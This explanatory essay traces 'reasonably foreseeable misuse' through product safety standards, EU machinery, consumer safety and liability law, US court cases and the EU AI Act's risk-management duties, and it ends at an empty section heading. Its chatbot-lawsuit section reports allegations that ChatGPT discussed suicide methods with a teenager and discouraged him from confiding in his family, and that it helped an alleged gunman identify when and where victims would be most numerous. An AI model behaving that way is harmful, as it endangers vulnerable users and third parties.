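# Reasonably foreseeable misuse in product safety law and the EU AI Act

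## What product safety law counts as foreseeable misuse

In product safety law, where the term originates, reasonably foreseeable misuse means use of a product that the maker did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. Manufacturers assessing a machine's risks must plan for such misuse as well as for proper use. The European Union wrote the term into its machinery law and later into the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act's definition also covers misuse that can result from interaction with other systems.

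A mobile crane shows why the law requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse. Before lifting, the operator should extend the stabilisers, legs that widen the crane's base to keep the load from tipping it over. Extending them takes time and space, so on a cramped site, with one small load left to move at the end of the day, some operators will lift without them, even if they have read the manual. A crane that is safe only when operators follow every instruction will eventually fall on someone, quite possibly someone who was not operating it. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) lists using a crane without its stabilisers as an example of misuse.

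### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for committees that write safety standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a harmful event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. A crane without its stabilisers poses a smaller risk in an empty field than beside a bus stop, although the hazard is the same.

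Intended use is use in line with the information that comes with the product or, if there is none, with "generally understood patterns of usage". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". In a note, ISO/IEC add that this includes the behaviour of all types of users, such as children, elderly people and people with disabilities. On its wording, the definition requires only that the behaviour be readily predictable, whether the user was confused, hurried or malicious.

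ISO/IEC also set out the order in which to work:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and anyone else whom the product affects.
2. Identify the intended use and assess the reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Identify every hazard that arises at each stage of the product's life, from installation through operation and repair to disposal.
4. Estimate and evaluate the risk that each hazard poses to the people concerned, if need be by comparison with similar products.
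5. If the risk is not tolerable, reduce it until it is.

The designer considers misuse at step two, before looking for hazards, and therefore estimates the risk for a crane on its wheels alone in the same way as for one on its stabilisers. The designer repeats the procedure because a measure against one risk can create another. ISO/IEC anticipate suppliers' complaint that customers do not use products as intended, and reply that design should still take known behaviour into account.

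### From a guide for committees to a legal duty

The previous edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), already defined reasonably foreseeable misuse in almost the same words as the 2014 edition. The definitions of intended use and harm have changed slightly more. In 1999, intended use depended solely on the supplier's information, so a product had no defined intended use if the supplier provided none. The 2014 edition covers that case by falling back on common patterns of usage. It also changed "physical injury" to "injury" at the start of the definition of harm.

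The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, repeats Guide 51's 1999 definition but refers to the instructions for use instead of the supplier's intention. Misuse is therefore use "in a way not intended in the instructions for use" that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. The more important difference is that the Directive binds manufacturers through national law, whereas Guide 51 addresses people who write standards. A manufacturer must determine the limits of the machine, which include both the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must consider both when designing the machine and drafting the instructions, and it must build the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.

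The manufacturer writes the instructions, so it also decides where intended use ends, and the European Commission accepts this. A machine for working metal need not be safe for working wood, and a work platform need not double as a crane, though the manufacturer must state precisely the limits on which safety depends, such as the maximum load, slope or wind speed. Forbidding a use in the manual makes that use misuse, but the manufacturer must still deal with it if people will predictably do it anyway.

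### Which behaviour is predictable

No manufacturer has to plan for every possible misuse. Some kinds are predictable, the European Commission writes, on the basis of three sorts of evidence: experience with the same type of machine or a similar one, accident investigations, and knowledge about human behaviour. For examples of the behaviour in question the Commission turns to ISO 12100, the basic standard on safe machine design. ISO 12100 is a harmonised standard, which means that a machine built to it enjoys a presumption of meeting the matching legal requirements once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The list in its 2010 edition has six entries:

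- The operator loses control of the machine.
- Someone reacts by reflex to a malfunction, an incident or a failure.
- Someone is careless or not concentrating.
- Someone takes the "line of least resistance" in carrying out a task.
- People are under pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances.
- Certain people, such as children, behave as such people do.

The first three are lapses. The next two are choices that look sensible to the worker. The Commission gives similar examples, in which nobody intends harm. The driver of an earthmoving truck leaves the cab door open in hot weather, which makes the air filter and noise insulation ineffective. Two people operate a press designed for one.

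Evidence of foreseeable misuse is mostly about the past. This is not much of a problem for cranes and presses, which have decades of accident reports. The maker of a new kind of machine has no such record and must rely on similar machines and general knowledge of how people behave, so there is much more room to dispute what it should have foreseen.

A predictable misuse has to be included in the risk assessment. How much the manufacturer has to do about it then depends, as usual, on the combined probability and severity of the harm. The Commission notes that a rare misuse can still be a serious risk if it may result in death or severe injury.

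### Why a warning comes last

The Directive requires manufacturers to address risks in a set order, often called the three-step method. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through safe design, then add guards and other protective measures against the risks that remain, and only then inform users about any risks still left. The European Commission interprets this to mean that manufacturers must exhaust the possibilities of each step before moving to the next, and that the order also applies to measures against misuse.

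For the crane, safe design means a shape and weight distribution that make it stable to begin with. Protective measures include the stabilisers and an interlock that prevents an operator from using the crane until they are in position. The Commission names such interlocks as a technical means of preventing foreseeable misuse, along with devices that stop a lifting machine from taking too heavy a load. A warning on the crane and a passage in the manual then cover any misuse that these devices cannot entirely prevent.

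ISO/IEC justify this order on the grounds that safety built into the product's own characteristics is likely to last. Experience has shown that even good guards fail or that people defeat them, and users may not follow the information they receive. Warnings are even less reliable against misuse, because misuse is by definition a departure from the instructions and a warning is one more instruction. The operator who lifts without extending the stabilisers has already disregarded the manual, so a stronger warning in it will mostly reach operators who already extend them.

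The rule that warnings may not replace design and protective measures applies only "when these are possible, taking into account the state of the art", in the European Commission's words. The preamble to the Directive adds technical and economic requirements to these considerations. If no workable interlock exists for a machine, a warning may be the right answer, but a manufacturer that relies on a warning needs to be able to explain why it could not do better.

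International standards and EU law differ on how far a manufacturer must reduce risk. Under Guide 51, the manufacturer may stop once the risk is tolerable, meaning at a level that society accepts in the given context. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027 and has no such stopping point. The manufacturer must eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise the risks, and any risk left after that is residual risk. This difference affects how manufacturers must deal with misuse. If the risk only had to be tolerable, a manufacturer might judge that cranes operated without stabilisers tip over rarely enough, and use a warning sticker even though an interlock was available.

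This disagreement has helped delay the revision of ISO 12100. *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides presenting the French objections, records that the first draft failed in the European vote and the second failed in both the European and international votes. The French worry that manufacturers could read a diagram in the draft as permission to leave in risks they could have reduced. In CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, the European Trade Union Confederation likewise presses for the EU's own term, residual risk. A further draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for public comment until 14 September 2026, and the 2010 edition remains current. The 2014 edition of Guide 51 also remains current. ISO/IEC placed it under periodic review in October 2024, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction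 for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it.

### A careless user, a guard remover and a thief

Carelessness clearly counts as foreseeable misuse. ISO 12100 lists it by name, and the Directive separately requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human error does not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer of a press must therefore consider the operator who reaches towards the moving parts while talking to a colleague.

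If an operator deliberately removes the guard from a press to work faster, that is still foreseeable misuse, even though it goes against the instructions. The European Commission states that predictable misuse may be intentional or unintentional, and asks manufacturers to pay particular attention to whatever may lead people to remove, disable or defeat guards.

The detailed rules require that guards not be easy to bypass. If a fixed guard sometimes has to be removed, removing it must require a tool, so that removal is, in the Commission's phrase, "an intended action needing some thought and time". Wing nuts and quick-release fasteners therefore don't meet the requirement. Where possible, the guard must not stay in place once someone has undone its fixings, so that nobody mistakes a loose guard for a secure one.

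Other rules address the reasons people misuse machines. Operators may be tempted to remove a guard that blocks their view of the work, so the Commission suggests transparent guards or cameras instead. If a task requires the machine to run with a guard open, the manufacturer must provide a special operating mode for it. That mode must switch off all other modes, allow dangerous movements only while the operator keeps a control pressed, restrict those movements to conditions of reduced risk, and prevent the machine from being started through its sensors. If the manufacturer cannot meet all four conditions, it must make the work area safe by other means. This approach is rather humane, because it requires the manufacturer to offer a safer way of working to people who would otherwise remove the guard to finish a job.

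The third user is a thief who steals an excavator from a building site and uses it to tear a cash machine out of a wall. Suppose thieves have done this so often that any police officer could predict another case. On the Directive's wording alone, this might seem to count as foreseeable misuse that the manufacturer must address, because the use is outside the instructions and the behaviour is readily predictable.

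European standards writers have tried to rule out that reading. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), by a joint group of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior" and from use in good faith. The word "lawful" appears in neither Guide 51 nor the Directive. The group classes everything else as abuse, which it describes as use that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate, or use that the user fully knows to be unlawful. Either condition is enough, so a perfectly predictable crime still counts as abuse, which manufacturers need not consider when they develop a product. The group makes an exception for some areas, such as security. That exception is hard to avoid, since a lock has to be designed on the assumption that someone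 will try to break it.

The argument for excluding criminal misuse is that a duty to design against every hostile user would have no clear limit, and that criminals, unlike tired operators, can be persistent and inventive in getting around safeguards. The argument against is that manufacturers must plan for misuse because it is predictable and people get hurt, and the user's guilt does not make the injury less predictable or less severe.

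The distinction between good and bad faith is also hard to apply to the middle case, where a worker removes a guard. If workplace law forbids workers to disable guards, a press operator who knows this and removes one anyway is knowingly breaking the law. Read literally, the CEN-CENELEC text would class that as abuse, which the manufacturer may ignore, but the Commission's guide treats it as misuse that deserves particular attention. The sensible way to reconcile the two is probably to read "unlawful" as referring to the purpose of the use, such as theft or assault, and not to a breach of safety rules during ordinary work, although the joint group did not write that.

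*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* is, by its own terms, not a mandatory guide. It offers common understandings rather than definitions, and possible input to a future revision of Guide 51. It lets each standards committee decide, with regard to the applicable EU law, whether to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. By contrast, KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, argues in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* that standards should address such misuse along with intended use. The European Commission's guide is not law either. Only the Directive and the national provisions that implement it are binding, and they do not expressly exclude unlawful use. Liability law separately determines whether a manufacturer must pay for damage after a misuse.

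### Malicious third parties in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation keeps the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse practically unchanged. Its additions on hostile behaviour are in the technical requirements of Annex III. The Directive required control systems to withstand operating stresses and "external influences". Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation, as adopted in 2023, extends these influences to "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

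Section 1.1.9 covers corruption, meaning tampering. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical to the machine's compliance with the safety requirements and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". Hardware that gives access to such software must have the same protection. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. A crane maker who offers remote maintenance must therefore consider an intruder who switches off the overload limiter over the network, even though that intruder acts unlawfully and in bad faith.

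According to the preamble, measures taken under this duty should be proportionate and limited to protecting the safety of the product. It is less clear what makes a malicious attempt reasonably foreseeable, because Annex III defines foreseeable misuse but not foreseeable malice. Accident statistics, the classic evidence, are a poor guide to the behaviour of attackers, who change their methods when the old ones stop working.

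Manufacturers have found other parts of the new rules unclear too. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and a related rule on keeping logs, arguing that the requirements were unclear and that the harmonised standards would not arrive until late 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the EU's machinery expert group endorsed a first set of non-binding guidance chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on tampering and control systems.

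That was eleven weeks before the Regulation applies. The Official Journal originally gave the date as 14 January 2027, and a correction changed it to 20 January, as a comparison by IBF Solutions shows. The EU amended the Regulation in 2026 to align it with the AI Act. The Northern Ireland Assembly examined the amendment because the Regulation also applies there, and it still gives the date as 20 January.

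The new wording covers only attackers who interfere with a machine and make it behave in a way its designer did not want, like the intruder who disables the overload limiter. The thief in the excavator may interfere with nothing once the engine is running. The controls and safety devices all work, and the damage happens because the person in the cab intends it. On a natural reading, rules about corrupted software and malicious attempts on control systems hardly address this case. The closest measure in machinery law is access control. The European Commission lists devices that restrict a machine's operation to authorised persons among the technical means against foreseeable misuse. Such a device might stop the thief from starting the engine, but it would not stop an owner with the same plan.

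## Foreseeable misuse in consumer safety and liability law

Safety law determines what misuse a maker must plan for before it sells a product, while liability law determines whether the maker must pay after the product injures someone. A company may sell a badly designed product for years, in breach of the safety rules, and owe no damages because nobody is hurt. Another may assess every risk it can think of and still be held liable for an injury.

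### The EU's test of a safe product

The maker of a candle shaped like a cupcake intends people to burn it, but a small child may well try to eat it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since December 2024 to consumer products with risks that more specific EU rules do not cover. It allows businesses to sell only safe products, which are those that, "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", present no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with their use. Any such risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection.

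The Regulation does not define misuse separately, but foreseeable conditions of use include some misuse. Anyone assessing a product must consider whether its appearance is likely to lead consumers to use it in a way the designer did not plan. The Regulation gives the example of products that resemble food, which children might put in their mouths. The assessment also covers other products that people will foreseeably use with this one and, where the nature of the product requires it, the effects of any ability to learn and protection against malicious third parties. Foreseeability also affects which products the Regulation covers, since a tool made for professionals falls under it if consumers are likely to use it too.

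The manufacturer must analyse the risks before sale and keep the technical documentation for ten years. Whether a product is legally dangerous depends on its risk, so authorities can act against the candle before any child has choked on it. The Regulation is less strict than machinery law in one respect. Machinery manufacturers must minimise any risk they cannot eliminate, but under the Regulation a candle is not dangerous merely because a safer one is feasible or already sold by a competitor.

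### The EU's test of a defective product

If a child does choke, the family can sue under the rules in the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). They have to prove that the candle was defective, that the child suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. A maker that breaks the safety rules is therefore more likely to lose a liability case, although a product can meet those rules and still be defective.

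Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, listed "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product". The final article omits misuse, but the preamble explains that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. It also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

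This standard differs from Guide 51's test of readily predictable behaviour. The theft of the excavator may be predictable, but a court is unlikely to call it "not unreasonable". The Directive thus seems to exclude much of what European standards writers call abuse, whether or not the user broke the law. The worker who removes a guard is a harder case. A court might well find the removal reasonable if the guard made the job nearly impossible, but unreasonable if the worker simply disliked it. The preamble helps courts interpret the Directive but does not bind them by itself.

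If a product is defective, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability. A company that sells a heating controller with a security hole therefore remains fully liable to the householder even if a hacker exploited the hole. Someone else's crime matters mainly when the court decides whether the product was defective. The injured person's own fault, however, may reduce or remove the maker's liability.

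The Directive covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance notes that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so a reader cannot use the Directive to sue over the contents of an e-book. It is unclear how this exclusion applies to a chatbot, which is software that produces information. An injured user would presumably argue that the software malfunctioned when it generated a dangerous answer, and the developer would argue that the answer is information, like a page in a book.

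Courts have not yet had to settle the point. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

### Misuse in American courts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, so the rules on foreseeable misuse can differ between states. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A similar rule applies to warnings. Comment m limits liability to uses that a seller can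 reasonably be expected to foresee, so sellers need not guard against every conceivable use and abuse.

Comment p deals with misuse and alteration. As In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains, the Restatement's comments can make a manufacturer liable for foreseeable misuse. But misuse does not give the injured person a separate ground for suing. It bears on the ordinary issues in the case:

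- **Defect.** If the product was reasonably safe for every use the maker should have foreseen, a strange use does not make it defective. Fischer (1979) considered this the normal role of misuse in product cases.
- **Causation.** Even if the maker fell short, the user's conduct may be so remote from that failing that the law treats it as the real cause.
- **Comparative fault.** If the defect and the injured person's carelessness both contributed, many states divide the loss between them.

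US states differ on whether a manufacturer is liable when a worker removes a machine guard. New Jersey courts have held manufacturers liable for alterations of this kind if they were objectively foreseeable. New York's highest court refused to do so in a similar case, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". A manufacturer that must plan for guard removal under EU machinery law might therefore be liable for the resulting injury in New Jersey but not in New York.

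### Cologne on a lit candle

In June 1969, in a Maryland basement, a 15-year-old girl poured cologne onto a lit candle, below the flame, to scent it. The cologne ignited and burned her friend Nancy Moran, 17, who was standing nearby. The cologne was more than 82 per cent alcohol, and its vapour could catch fire at about room temperature. The bottle carried no warning, though the maker, Fabergé, put one on the spray version.

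A jury awarded Moran $27,000, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. In *Moran v. Williams* (1974), the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland upheld the judge. It defined the issue as whether Fabergé should have foreseen that two teenage girls would try to scent a burning candle by pouring Tigress cologne on it. Defining the issue that specifically made it almost certain that the answer would be no.

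Maryland's highest court, the Court of Appeals, defined foreseeability more broadly in *Moran v. Faberge* (1975). The majority asked whether the harm fell within a "general field of danger which should have been anticipated". Fabergé could foresee that its cologne might come into contact with a flame in the home, for instance if someone struck a match at a dressing table or knocked the bottle onto a candle. The company did not need to foresee the exact sequence of events, and the court restored the verdict.

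Such a general danger was enough partly because adding a few words to a label costs almost nothing. The court therefore thought that weighing the risk against the cost would almost always favour warning people about a hidden danger. The same degree of foresight might not have been enough if the only remedy had been to stop selling cologne. Fabergé could point to 27 years of sales without an accident, but the majority treated that record as evidence for the jury to consider, not as decisive.

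Judge O'Donnell dissented. He agreed that a manufacturer need not foresee the exact sequence of events, but said the earlier cases had included evidence that the use itself was foreseeable, as well as the general danger. In one, a 14-month-old child died after drinking furniture polish, and the manufacturer already knew of 32 similar incidents, ten of them fatal.

### Fertiliser in a bomb

The law treats misuse very differently when it is a serious crime. In 1993 terrorists set off a bomb under the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. The building's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued companies that it said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. It alleged that they had long known how easily people could turn ammonium nitrate and urea into explosives, and that they could have prevented this. A 1968 patent described how to make ammonium nitrate fertiliser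 non-detonable by adding five to ten per cent of another fertiliser, at nominal extra cost, and from 1985 anyone could use the process for free.

The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999). The judges assumed that the Port Authority's factual allegations were true and still found that the companies owed it no duty. The fertiliser was not explosive as sold. The terrorists made it dangerous by mixing it with other chemicals, after it had left the makers' control and for a purpose "entirely foreign" to the one the makers intended.

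The court also held that the bombing was not objectively foreseeable. New Jersey's test depends on what makers could reasonably have anticipated given the industry's general experience. In the court's view, the companies' alleged knowledge of earlier bombings showed at most what they themselves had foreseen. The court considered an event like this a "remote or theoretical possibility", given a few attacks over 30 years and one accidental explosion.

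The court's reasoning on foreseeability is the least convincing part of the decision. One stated purpose of the patent was to deter criminals from making bombs, and the Port Authority alleged that several European countries had restricted such fertilisers, some of them because of terrorism. Such precautions are usually a response to more than a theoretical risk. The court's reasoning was stronger when it relied on the alteration of the fertiliser and on fairness, which in New Jersey can defeat a duty even where harm is foreseeable. Under New York law, it found, the claim would have failed even if the misuse had been foreseeable. It cited a case in which a customer died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The maker had no duty to design against such tampering, although the same thing had happened four years earlier.

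The Third Circuit relied partly on a case about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the alleged manufacturers could not have foreseen that their ammonium nitrate fertiliser would be used to destroy a federal building. The court therefore treated the bombers' crime as a supervening cause, an independent act that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The product liability claim also failed, according to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, because the fertiliser was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer.

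The judges in the fertiliser cases described the harm narrowly, as an attack like the one on the World Trade Center or the destruction of a particular building. If they had asked, as in *Moran*, whether the harm fell within a general field of danger, bombs made from fertiliser would have been much easier to foresee. The Port Authority might still have lost, because the fertiliser had no hidden tendency to explode in normal use. But the companies would have had to win on that ground, or on fairness, rather than by arguing that a bombing was unforeseeable.

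### The chatbot lawsuits

Plaintiffs are now testing these rules against chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with their son, offered to help write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but no one intervened.

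OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer. It argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause of the death, Raine's own misuse and unforeseeable or improper use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited terms that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

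The terms of use give OpenAI limited protection. They can be evidence that a use was not intended, and perhaps that the user was partly at fault, but not that the use was unforeseeable. If anything, a company that forbids people to discuss suicide methods with its chatbot has shown that it expected some of them to try. In the EU, the new Directive would also prevent a maker from using contract terms to exclude its liability to the injured person.

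The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 raises the problem of criminal misuse more directly. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. The accused gunman has pleaded not guilty. State authorities had said that ChatGPT gave him information about when and where there would be the most victims, and about guns and ammunition (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

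OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful, according to a statement in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In its motion to dismiss, the company argues that it had no means of knowing about the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no ruling on the motion.

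Chabba agreed to no terms of use and did nothing wrong, so the defence that OpenAI raised against the Raine family is of little use here. OpenAI has to rely on arguments closer to those of the fertiliser makers, such as that harmless facts, like harmless fertiliser, became dangerous only when a criminal combined them. Joshi's best answer is probably that, on her account, ChatGPT helped with much of the combining during the conversation, whereas the fertiliser makers took no part in mixing the chemicals.

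An earlier Florida case gives some support to both sides. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge allowed most of a mother's claims over her son's suicide to go forward. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, so the case will not produce a final judgment on either point.

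Some of the newer suits avoid much of the misuse problem. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Misuse by some customers is a weak defence for a company that misled them about how safe its product was. Private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen other cases in California, where the courts have grouped many of them into one coordinated proceeding.

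### Some users, or this user

Joshi's case depends heavily on whether OpenAI had to foresee that some ChatGPT users would plan violence (general foreseeability) or that this user was dangerous (particular foreseeability).

The widow's side argues both. *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI "knew this would happen", which fits the general version. But the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT, and by extension OpenAI, should have realised where the combination of the alleged shooter's inputs would lead, according to *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (LegalReader, 2026). *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (Waagmeester, 2026) reports the allegation that the chats taken together would have alerted "any thinking human".

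General foreseeability is hard to deny, and it may carry considerable weight under Florida law. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the state's supreme court held that a duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk for others. The specific injury matters later, when the court considers causation, and even then the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. But American courts are generally reluctant to hold anyone responsible for a stranger's crimes, and the fertiliser cases show that they may remain reluctant even when similar attacks have happened before.

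Chatbots differ most from ordinary products in particular foreseeability. A fertiliser company knows nothing about a bag once a customer has taken it away. A chatbot company runs the product on its own computers and can examine each message, so it may have evidence about one dangerous person that a traditional manufacturer would never see. But it can still misinterpret the messages. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a screening system catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. Among ten million users, it would flag about ten attackers and 10,000 harmless people, including novelists and worried parents. Reading whole conversations should make screening more accurate, which is why the allegation about the combined chats matters so much.

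What the company should have foreseen also determines what it should have done. If it had reason to suspect this user, it could have closed his account or called the police. If it knew only that some users are dangerous, it would have had to change how ChatGPT answers everyone. That is easy for a request to plan a massacre, since refusing doesn't harm honest users. It is much harder for a question about when the student union is busiest, which thousands of students might ask to plan their lunch.

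## What the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Unlike liability law, the AI Act sets duties that apply before sale, and its main safety duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their role in a product that other EU safety law regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness or ranking emergency calls.

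### How the definition changed

The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3 of the Act closely follows the one in machinery law, but every part differs slightly.

| | Machinery law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The use departs from | the instructions for use | the intended purpose |
| It may result from | "readily predictable human behaviour" | "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" |
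| It may also result from | no other cause | "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" |

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, promotional material, sales statements and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use they specify. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. In the manual, it tells employers to read every application, but in its brochure, it promises that they will no longer have to read weak ones. An employer who stops reading the low-ranked applications is misusing the software under the machinery wording, but under the AI Act the provider can hardly call this misuse, because its brochure advertised it.

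The change from "readily predictable" to "reasonably foreseeable" could widen the duty. Some behaviour is hard to predict without observing users, but a provider would discover it by watching a few of them at work, and a reasonable provider might be expected to do that. However, Recital 65, part of the Act's preamble, still refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", which suggests that lawmakers did not intend a large change. If the recital and the article conflict, the article prevails. The difference matters most for a new system, because providers must collect data after sale and will learn about common misuse that way.

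The AI Act's addition of interaction with other systems covers cases in which no user does anything unusual. An emergency control centre might connect its call-ranking software to a telephone system that automatically sends low-ranked calls to the back of the queue. Both programs work as designed, but a caller wrongly ranked low now waits several minutes before anyone listens. Under the machinery wording, one would have to trace this to somebody's predictable behaviour, perhaps that of the technician who connected the two programs, but the AI Act does not require this.

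The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does not require the user to act lawfully or in good faith, whereas the 2021 guidance from the European standards organisations does. A recent amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes it harder to read such a limit into the Act. It bans certain systems that can generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system not intended for this purpose can escape the ban if it has adequate safeguards, which must take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and much of that misuse is deliberate and criminal.

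### Article 9, step by step

The central duty is in Article 9, which requires providers to run and document a risk management process throughout the system's life. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
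2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after sale.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified in intended use.

Providers probably have to reduce the risks of misuse as well as estimate them, although this list, read literally, only requires them to estimate the risks. Paragraph 5 of the same article requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include risks from misuse, and Recital 65 also calls for mitigation measures for misuse. A provider could argue that paragraph 5 only governs measures adopted under the fourth step, but it would be odd to make a company estimate a risk and then let it do nothing.

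The order of measures resembles the three-step method in machinery law. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must add controls for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, train them. When choosing measures, it must consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have and the setting in which they will probably use the system.

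The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable". This standard is closer to the tolerable risk in Guide 51 than to the stricter rule in machinery law. But even when a risk is acceptable, the provider must reduce it further if it can feasibly do so through design.

Providers must test the system before sale, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and help the provider choose its risk management measures. Article 9's rules on testing do not mention misuse, but the only convincing way to choose a measure against misuse is to try it on the sort of people who might misuse the system.

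Finally, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The provider of call-ranking software, for example, would have to consider how the system might affect a child who whispers or a caller whose speech is slurred after a stroke.

Older commentary on the Act can be misleading on these points because much of it discusses the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Parliament and the Council made several changes before the law was published in July 2024 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The proposal required providers to identify the foreseeable risks of each high-risk system, without limiting that step to intended use. It also expressly required residual risk to be acceptable under foreseeable misuse. The final text contains neither provision. Lawmakers also added the words "including other AI systems"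 to the definition of misuse, as well as the limit in Article 9(3).

### Limits on the duty, and the role of human oversight

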